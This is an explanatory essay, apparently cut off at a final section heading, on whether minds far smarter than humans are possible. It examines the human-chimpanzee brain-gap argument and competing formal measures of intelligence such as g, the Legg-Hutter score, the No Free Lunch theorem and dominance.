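# Whether minds much smarter than the smartest humans are possible, and the argument from the small gap between human and chimpanzee brains

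## The claim and the argument for it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A common argument that such minds are possible compares humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has largely the same structure, yet humans have developed linear algebra, built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. The argument is that if such a modest difference in brains goes with such a large difference in achievement, another modest difference, in an altered brain or a machine, could produce a mind roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

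### How the argument arose

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made an earlier version of the argument using lizards instead of chimpanzees. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He reasoned that the main problem might therefore be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton "and better" would add only a small percentage to that cost. Good gave no calculation to support these claims.

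Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives the definition that most later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good was partly answering the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Good also noted that whale brains, on the figures then available to him, contain about three times as many neurons as human brains, and wrote, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" The remark reads as a joke, but it is also an early sign of a problem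 with inferring intelligence from brain size alone.

The philosopher David Chalmers defined more exact terms in *The Singularity* (2010). He used AI to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers treats AI++ and superintelligence as the same thing. A mind as far above the best human as humans are above chimpanzees would be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense given above and would easily count as AI+, but it might fall short of AI++.

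It is unclear who first used the chimpanzee in this comparison instead of the lizard or the mouse. Luke Muehlhauser's online book on the subject uses both the mouse and the chimpanzee. One chapter, *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), compares the gap between Einstein and a village idiot with the far larger gap between the village idiot and a mouse. Another, *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), likens humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees watching humans invent fire, farming and writing, though that passage is more about power than brains. *AI risk*, an executive summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the brain comparison most plainly. It describes the human brain as "not much bigger" than the chimpanzee's and credits the extra neurons with the difference between a few hundred thousand animals with basic wooden tools and several billion with heavy industry.

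The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a more careful version to a wide audience in a 2015 TED talk, *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are?* Bostrom said that human and chimpanzee brains are "basically the same thing", except that the human brain is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. He inferred that the differences are minor, since only about 250,000 generations separate living humans and chimpanzees from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. He concluded that if relatively minor changes lead from Kanzi, a bonobo famous for communicating with symbols, to the physicist Edward Witten, then any further change that significantly altered "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences.

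As stated, that corollary is close to a truism, because it covers only changes that make a significant difference to thinking. The claim that needs an argument is that some such changes remain to be made.

### Hardware and algorithm

Versions of the argument treat Bostrom's two items, size and wiring, differently. A mind's hardware is its physical resources: the number of its processing units, their connections, their speed and their memory. Its algorithm is how it uses that hardware, including the wiring plan, the learning rules and the ways of representing problems. In a kitchen, a second oven is hardware and a better recipe is algorithm. The distinction is not perfectly sharp in brains, where the connections are physical parts and their arrangement is a large part of the algorithm, but it is sharp enough for this argument. The hardware gap is the physical difference between a human and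 a chimpanzee brain. The hardware-gap argument is the inference that, because this small gap has large effects, minds far above the human level are possible.

*AI risk* attributes the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to the extra neurons in the human brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the conclusion, disagrees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts the human brain at around four times the size of the chimpanzee's, but says this "tells us very little" because most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If scaling up the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than an ape's, had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. Yudkowsky also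 points out that a brain 25 per cent larger than average cannot automatically yield a superintelligence, since some living people already have brains of that size.

### The argument in five premises

The following reconstruction of the argument draws on all of these writers, though none of them sets it out in numbered steps or would accept this version without changes.

1. One mind can exceed another in intelligence, in some sense that matters.
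2. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in hardware.
3. That small difference explains much of the large difference in ability.
4. The human level is not a ceiling, so further changes could bring comparable gains.
5. Machines or altered brains could realise such changes.

If all five hold, minds far smarter than the smartest humans are possible.

Chalmers explicitly states the first premise as an assumption, because someone might deny that intelligence is a single property, or that anyone can measure it across very different systems. Without some way to compare intelligence, formal or informal, "smarter than any human" has no meaning.

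Whether the fourfold difference between human and chimpanzee brains counts as small depends on the comparison. It is not small for an organ that uses about a fifth of the human body's energy. It is small compared with the difference between wooden tools and heavy industry, which is the comparison the argument needs. It is also small compared with what an engineer could do with a machine, since quadrupling the hardware may only require buying more.

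Most of the dispute is over whether the difference in hardware explains the difference in ability. If Yudkowsky is right, premise 3 is strictly false. It can be repaired by counting changes in wiring as well as size and arguing, as Bostrom does, that all these changes together must be minor because evolution had so little time to make them. The repaired argument is more plausible, but it gives less reason to expect smarter minds. If size explained the difference, anyone wanting a smarter mind would know to increase the size further. If a few changes of algorithm explain it, someone has to find the next ones, and the speed with which evolution found the last few is only weak evidence about how many are left.

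Nate Soares draws a different lesson from much the same evidence in *Four Background Claims* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. He argues that because the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, whatever sets humans apart cannot be extremely complicated, and engineers should in time be able to understand and program it. This argument supports the possibility of human-level machines, but does not by itself show that smarter ones are possible.

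Premise 4 is that there is room above the human level, and the chimpanzee comparison supports it less than one might expect. A large gain in the past shows only that large gains were available then. If the human gain came from crossing a one-time threshold, such as acquiring language, a second change of the same size need not bring an equal gain. Writers who defend the premise therefore mostly turn to other evidence, about why human brains stopped where they did. Muehlhauser calls the human level an accidental marker, set by such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through a primate's birth canal. Good suggested in 1962 that the head may be about as large as it can be without making a human top-heavy. If constraints like these fixed the human level, that level is not a limit on thought itself, and a mind without a skull would escape them. Soares compares the idea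 that humans are perfectly designed reasoners to the idea that aeroplanes could not fly faster than birds.

Good also considered the opposite possibility, in an endnote that later versions tend to leave out. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good thought the physical explanations more acceptable and considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling that would keep it below the level of gifted humans. Both Good and Chalmers rely on judgements of plausibility here. An opponent can say that humans are as intelligent as a system could be, or that they sit on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. Chalmers thinks neither claim is very plausible at the outset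 but does not claim to refute them.

The last premise concerns how smarter minds could be produced. Chalmers calls a method of producing minds extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since anyone with a learning algorithm that reaches the human level can keep improving the algorithm and train it for longer. Chalmers also allows for changing existing brains through genetics, drugs, surgery, implants or education, though a biological core may limit the gains. Good's fallback, in case machines did hit a ceiling,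 was to breed people of greater genius than any so far.

### A second route, from machines

Another argument for the conclusion is based on what the makers of a machine that can think as well as a human could then change about it. This argument doesn't use premises 2 and 3, so even proof that human and chimpanzee brains differ enormously wouldn't affect it.

This argument instead assumes that a machine can match human thinking. Chalmers's main argument for that assumption is that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave approximately as the brain does. Someone who believes that brains do something no artefact can reproduce will reject this, but could still accept the hardware-gap argument as applied to altered brains. An objection that defeats one argument therefore need not defeat the other.

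The next step in the argument is that machines that match human intelligence could go on to exceed it, because they have advantages over brains. Muehlhauser lists several. Human axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can pass signals about four million times faster. A machine can be the size of a building. Its makers can inspect and edit its algorithms, which humans can hardly do with their own. MIRI's *The Problem*, a later statement from Soares's institute, says that it is hard to widen the human birth canal but easy to give an AI ten times the computing power, sometimes just by connecting ten times as many chips. *AI risk* adds that once software has learned a skill, people can make any number of trained copies, which can all work together.

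These benefits are of two kinds, speed and quality. A mind has a speed advantage if it does the same thinking as a human in less time, like a practised typist who produces the same letter as a beginner in a tenth of the time. It has a quality advantage if it thinks better at the same speed. For example, a strong chess player can see in seconds a plan that a novice would not find in a week.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more than that. He used the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. A thousand years of dog life might still not add up to one human insight, but the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up.

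People who accept the conclusion disagree about how much speed alone would achieve. Yudkowsky holds that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. Soares puts more weight on speed. He argues that simulating a human brain at thousands of times its normal pace seems well within the bounds of physics, and that a team of humans running a thousand times faster would surely outperform the same team at normal speed, if only because it could rapidly build itself better tools. Both views can be right, because a team may achieve vastly more per year without any member becoming able to grasp ideas that were previously beyond them. People usually picture a superintelligence as able to grasp such ideas, and speed does not obviously provide that ability. Soares also expects better reasoners,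 but gives less argument for them.

### Possibility, forecast and explosion

"Possible" here means that the laws of nature allow such a mind and that some process could create it, not that anyone will. A successful ban on superintelligence, for example, would not show that it is impossible. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, but only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

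Whether such minds are possible is a separate question from when they will arrive, and early forecasts of the date have a poor record. In 1962 Good guessed that the decisive machines would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave 2021 as the date of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control or comprehension, but he later disowned the estimate. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's method, often an extrapolation from computer hardware, but it is almost no evidence about whether such machines can exist. Soares also distinguishes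 the two questions, reporting that researchers at the institute tend to lack strong beliefs about timing but expect that machines can become significantly more intelligent than any human.

The intelligence explosion is a third claim, and the easiest to confuse with the first, because Good put both in one paragraph. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring a sufficient gain in the ability to design intelligence, and diminishing returns could stop the process. Superintelligence could still be possible without an explosion, if human engineers reached it slowly on their own. But an explosion can carry machines far past the human level only if intelligence that far above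 ours is possible. Good's remark that double the money might buy ultraintelligence is about whether such intelligence is possible, so its truth doesn't depend on machines designing other machines.

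## What "smarter" means and whether minds can be ranked

The first premise of the hardware-gap argument is that one mind can be more intelligent than another, in some sense that matters. Few people would doubt that a physicist is more intelligent than a chimpanzee. It is harder to say what the physicist has more of, and harder still to say how much of it a machine would need to exceed the physicist by as much as the physicist exceeds the chimpanzee. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several measures that might answer these questions.

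### Test scores and g

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or completing a pattern of shapes. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed these correlations to a single common factor, g, for general intelligence. To estimate g, psychologists give many tests to many people, measure how strongly the tests correlate with each other, and compute the one underlying score that best accounts for those correlations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that the standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that a person's score is stable over time and predicts academic performance well.

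Some critics, including Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites, argue that g is only a statistical artefact. But even if g is real, researchers found it by studying how people differ from one another, and other minds may differ in other ways. If a psychologist added a few thousand pocket calculators to the sample, each would get all the arithmetic right and all the vocabulary wrong, and the correlation between the two tests would disappear, even though the people's abilities were unchanged.

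IQ, the familiar score from such tests, is also limited because it only ranks people within a population. Testers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow the bell curve exactly, fewer than one person in 70 billion would reach 200, and that many people have never been alive at once, so an IQ of 1,000 for a machine would be meaningless. Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure instead, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

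A machine can also do well on IQ tests without being generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter describe a program with separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, which might earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless at anything else. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. Skill at such puzzles may go with a broader set of abilities in people, but it need not do so in machines.

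Comparisons with animals raise similar problems. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a visual test would underrate them. A tester also cannot tell an animal the goal and can only reward the right behaviour, so an animal that fails may never have worked out what the task was. A chimpanzee's low score on a human-designed test is therefore weaker evidence about its intelligence than it looks. The hardware-gap argument avoids this problem by relying on achievements instead of test scores.

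### Optimisation power divided by resources

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that makes no reference to human populations. He ranks every possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it, then finds what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent brought about. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times you must halve the full set of outcomes to reach that fraction. An agent that lands in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes has ten bits. Yudkowsky then takes into account the resources the agent used, and requires success across many domains. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), likewise treat intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources.

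Dividing optimisation power by the resources used in effect measures a mind's algorithm separately from its hardware. Consider an agent that tries options at random and keeps the best one. With a thousand tries it gets about ten bits of optimisation power, and with a million tries about twenty. It has done a thousand times the work for twice the optimisation power, so by this measure its intelligence has fallen to a five-hundredth of what it was. That result is fair, because the method is no cleverer with a million tries than with a thousand.

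Whether a mind is a superintelligence, though, depends only on what it can do. A warehouse-sized machine that makes better discoveries than any scientist counts, even if it does less thinking per watt than a brain. Legg and Hutter object to the division for a similar reason. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency is a key goal for AI developers but leave it out of their definition of intelligence.

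### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. A chess game, a maze or a coin-guessing game can all be environments, and the rewards determine what the goal is. The agent's score is

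Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule it uses to choose an action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives a weight of about one in a million.

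Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody expects 58, and a test-setter would mark it wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average if simple patterns count for more.

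Legg and Hutter then argue that the score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have followed which observations, and what reward came next, does better in almost every environment. One that remembers two steps back does better still, because it can learn patterns such as a reward for alternating between "up" and "down". Planning ahead also helps. In one of their environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times what resting would have given on that turn. An agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below even the simple agent with the table, because chess has a small weight in the score and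 Deep Blue can do nothing else.

Legg and Hutter reach this order by argument, because nobody can compute the scores. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any practical test must sample environments and approximate their weights. Nobody knows even roughly what a human would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score higher. The most general formal measure of intelligence available therefore does not yet establish that humans are smarter than existing programs, let alone by how much.

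A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, since a task that takes a long program in one programming language may be a single built-in command in another. Legg and Hutter (2007) knew that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor among highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another choice can bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that would rank first on the original machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum.

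They choose any behaviour, however foolish, and build a machine on which a very short program describes a trap. The trap looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as an agent follows the chosen behaviour, but at the first deviation, reward drops to zero for ever. Because the program is so short, the trap gets most of the weight, and only agents that behave in the chosen way score well.

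No one would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call another of their rigged machines unnatural. But ruling out rigged machines requires a principled way to pick a natural one, and no one has found one. One proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the same problem then arises in choosing the standard machine.

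### A test against ten years of expert work

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that defines superintelligence by comparison with people. The report uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

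They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group in at most a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group that could use any tool might first build an ASI and then give it the problem.

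Twenty thousand people working for ten years do 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to beat their result within one year. This is a much higher standard than exceeding the best individual human. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system that only matched human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between AGI and ASI.

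The test measures a machine's lead in people and years, which are easier to interpret than the program lengths in the Legg-Hutter score. It is hypothetical, because it would require assembling the experts and sending them back to 2010. It also combines speed and quality. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a system might pass by doing a very large amount of competent thinking, without having any idea that a human could not grasp. The phrase "virtually all tasks" also leaves open how to count tasks, and critics of ranking minds begin with that problem.

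### The objection that no single scale exists

The technology writer Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Kelly compares the popular picture of a ladder of intelligence, with mice below humans and a superintelligence above them, to the old ladder of evolution. Biologists have given up that ladder because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to beat humans at many things but no single one to beat them at everything, just as no machine today beats an average person at every physical task.

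These are two different claims, and they are in some tension. If "smarter" had no meaning even for a single ability, Kelly could not say that calculators exceed humans at arithmetic. If it does have meaning for each ability, so does "better than humans at everything", and Kelly's real claim is a prediction that no such mind will exist. The lack of a single ranking of all minds does not settle that prediction, because some pairs can still be ranked, as a dolphin and a flatworm easily can, even if ranking a parrot against a dolphin may be impossible.

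Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the case more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they see no way to sort these into types and weigh the types against one another that isn't arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different number. Trying not to favour human tasks makes the problem worse, because humans are hopeless at most of the alternatives. People cannot sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and almost all their plans would fail in interstellar space.

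They call the intelligence of AI systems "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make, as present systems already do. Human intelligence is "familiar" only because it resembles the speaker's own. They think AI with this mixed profile is much more likely than a general superintelligence that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that humans will probably keep an advantage in some area as long as machines have a different architecture from brains.

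But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. When nearly every reasonable weighting gives the same answer, a comparison doesn't need a uniquely correct weighting. Their argument rules out precise scores, and confident rankings of minds whose strengths differ, but not comparisons between minds that are very far apart, and a superintelligence is by definition far above the best humans.

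*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar 2026) reaches a related position through formal definitions. It treats a claim that a system is generally intelligent as undefined until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as generally intelligent. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If one system outscores another by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least a quarter of the probability must shift from some tasks to others before that lead disappears. Slight changes to every task at once are a bigger threat to such results. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways that no person would notice and still make an image-recognition program misidentify it. Chilson and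 Schwitzgebel compare such failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and argue that truly general intelligence is not feasible. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The exact theorem is both stronger and narrower than that.

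Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the scores it has seen so far to choose the next candidate. Then for any two such algorithms a and b, any number of trials m, and any sequence d of m scores,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

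where each sum runs over every possible function f, and P is the probability that the algorithm obtains exactly that sequence of scores in its first m trials. If every possible problem counts equally, all search algorithms therefore perform equally well on average, by any standard that depends only on the scores they find.

The smallest example has two candidates, X and Y, and two scores, 0 and 1. There are four possible problems: both candidates score 0, both score 1, only X scores 1, or only Y scores 1. An algorithm that tries X first finds a 1 on its first try in two of the four problems, and so does an algorithm that tries Y first. Knowing X's score doesn't help predict Y's, because Y scores 1 in half of the cases whatever X scores.

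The theorem treats every function as equally likely, which explains its result but also limits its relevance. Under that assumption, nothing an agent has seen tells it anything about what it has not seen, so learning is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply to an earlier version of the objection that their score does not weigh all environments equally, so the theorem does not apply to it. A more general reply is that anyone who used the theorem to show that nothing can be smarter than a human would also have to accept that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Averaged over all functions, both search no better than a procedure that tries options at random. The actual world has regularities, and minds can differ in how well they exploit them.

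Goldfeder and colleagues present their second argument as a restatement of the first, but it is about limited resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This is true if the first system divides its energy evenly, but it need not do so. Under the Legg-Hutter weights an even division would be foolish, because some finite collection of environments carries almost all of the total weight and an agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring the rest. The argument also compares systems with equal resources. A specialist may beat a generalist under that condition, and both may still beat a human if they have far more resources than a brain.

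Goldfeder and colleagues allow that machines can surpass people. In place of AGI, they propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans cannot do. They doubt that the same AI should both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and they want builders to combine specialized systems where necessary. A combined system that met their definition would be close to a superintelligence, differing mainly in that it might need time to learn each task.

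### LeCun and Hassabis

The same disagreement arose publicly in December 2025. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that LeCun had told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. As an example, he said humans are terrible at chess because they can't explore the tree of possible moves quickly or hold enough of it in memory.

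Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He added that it is remarkable that humans invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

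Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides think that real minds are specialised and that people can learn an impressive range of things. They differ over whether to call that range general.

Neither answer settles whether minds can be ranked. If "general" means able to learn anything given unlimited time and memory, then a human, a superintelligence and a slow computer with a good learning program all qualify, but they differ in what they can do within a lifetime. LeCun's chess example depends on the assumption that minds can be compared on a given task. He attributes humans' weaker performance to hardware, which is the kind of limit that defenders of the hardware-gap argument expect machines to escape.

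### Dominance

One way to compare minds without choosing how to weight different tasks is to check whether one mind dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Suppose three agents attempt two tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
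| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.6875 |

With the first pair of weights, A leads B by 0.50 to 0.45. With the weights swapped, B leads by 0.525 to 0.325. The Legg-Hutter score would give weights of 1/2 and 1/4 to environments with programs of one and two bits, and a different reference machine could swap them, so this is a small example of the problem that Leike and Hutter found. A beats B whenever task 1 has more than one and a half times the weight of task 2, and whether it should have that much weight depends on what one cares about. C beats both A and B under any positive weights because it scores higher than either of them on each task.

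Dominance depends on which tasks are in the set. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments no agent dominates any other. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Even AIXI, the theoretical ideal, has this limitation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which AIXI would drive worse than Google's software because the software starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. A superintelligence could not dominate humans on every conceivable task, just as humans do not dominate chimpanzees, or even squirrels, on every one.

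A more sensible set would contain the tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest using tasks of current and future human interest if the set of all computable tasks seems too broad. The set would still have to exclude tasks that only a human can do, such as giving a patient the company of another human who has had the same illness, because including them would make dominance fail for trivial reasons. That leaves tasks where only the result matters, not who or what produces it, such as proving theorems, designing engines, diagnosing diseases, forecasting and writing software.

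Dominance over humans on that set of tasks is plausible, and a weak form of it is easy to achieve. A person with a calculator does at least as well on every task as the same person without one, and better on some. Likewise, if a machine could match the best humans on every task, adding a chess program would make it dominate them. But a superintelligence would have to outperform humans by a large margin in virtually all domains, which a calculator does not enable its owner to do.

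Kelly doubts that any mind could manage this because of the engineer's rule that one cannot optimise every dimension at once. That rule applies when resources are fixed. A and B could divide the same resources differently between the two tasks, while C has more resources and beats both. A modern telephone is a better camera, calculator and map than most of the separate devices its owner might have carried forty years ago, although its functions compete for space and power. Kelly may still be right that no machine will ever surpass humans in virtually all domains, since some abilities may prove much harder to build than others. But that is a forecast about which machines people will be able to build, and it does not affect what "smarter" means.

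### Doing without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers wanted his argument to work even if there were no such thing as intelligence, so he replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are correspondingly better at creating systems with still more of it. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be a particular reasoning ability.

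In the formal version, each capacity has a measure that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates. The first assumption is that humans can create a system with more G than they have, and that from then on any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. The second is that any level of H, however high, comes with a high enough level of G. If the first system has 10 per cent more G than humans, each successor can then have at least 10 per cent more than its maker. A hundredfold increase in G takes at most 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, the increase in H takes at most 73 generations.

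Self-amplification is part of the argument for an intelligence explosion and isn't needed to show that much smarter minds are possible. The method is still useful here, because it replaces the question of whether a machine could be more intelligent than any human with separate questions about whether it could be far better at mathematics, engineering and military strategy. If the answer to each is yes, critics' objections to the word "intelligent" don't affect the conclusion.

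The restatement makes it obvious that the argument relies on correlations between capacities. Chalmers grants that a system might become a vastly better programmer without getting any better at solving social problems, and that capacities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines. He replies that the correlation only has to hold within at least one type of system that people can build. He adds that G does not have to correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer could be good at designing happy minds without being happy.

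These replies make broad superiority more plausible but do not establish it, and Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations between abilities a substantive open question. Human evolution offers some evidence that abilities rise together, since modern humans are far better at mathematics, toolmaking, planning and argument than the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. But this is a single case, and these abilities may have risen together because they all depend on one thing, such as language. A gain in one ability is therefore weak evidence of gains in the others, whichever measure of intelligence is used.

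### How large a gap is

Chalmers also raises the difficulty that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument for superintelligence succeeds, there is a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. This directly affects the comparison with chimpanzees. Suppose some measure gives a chimpanzee 10 and a human 1,000, a gap of 990 points. A mind as far above the human would then score 1,990. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase adds one point, the chimpanzee scores 1, the human 3 and the new mind about 3.3. The new mind is now only about 0.3 points above the human, while the human is 2 points above the chimpanzee. To be 2 points above the human on this scale, the new mind would have to score 5, which is 100,000 on the original scale.

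If one mind is ahead of another on a given measure, it stays ahead under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. This objection therefore doesn't affect the claim that a mind could be smarter than any human. But it does affect the claim that a mind could be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, because that claim has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. The premise that further changes in hardware or algorithm could bring "comparable" gains has the same problem. Chalmers proposes using only measures that agree well enough with intuition, so that a high score reflects what people would ordinarily call far greater than human intelligence.

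A less arbitrary way to compare two minds uses Genewein and colleagues' unit of people and years: how many of the weaker minds, working for how long, would equal one of the stronger? The measure is awkward because, for many of the things that separate humans from chimpanzees, no number is enough. A million chimpanzees working for ten years would not produce linear algebra. A mind that stood in the same relation to humans would solve problems that no group of humans could solve, whatever its size and however long it worked. Such problems may not exist, if humans can eventually understand anything understandable. The DeepMind test requires only that a mind beat a large but finite group of humans within a limited time, so a machine could pass it and still be closer to humans than humans are to chimpanzees.

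## How human and chimpanzee brains differ

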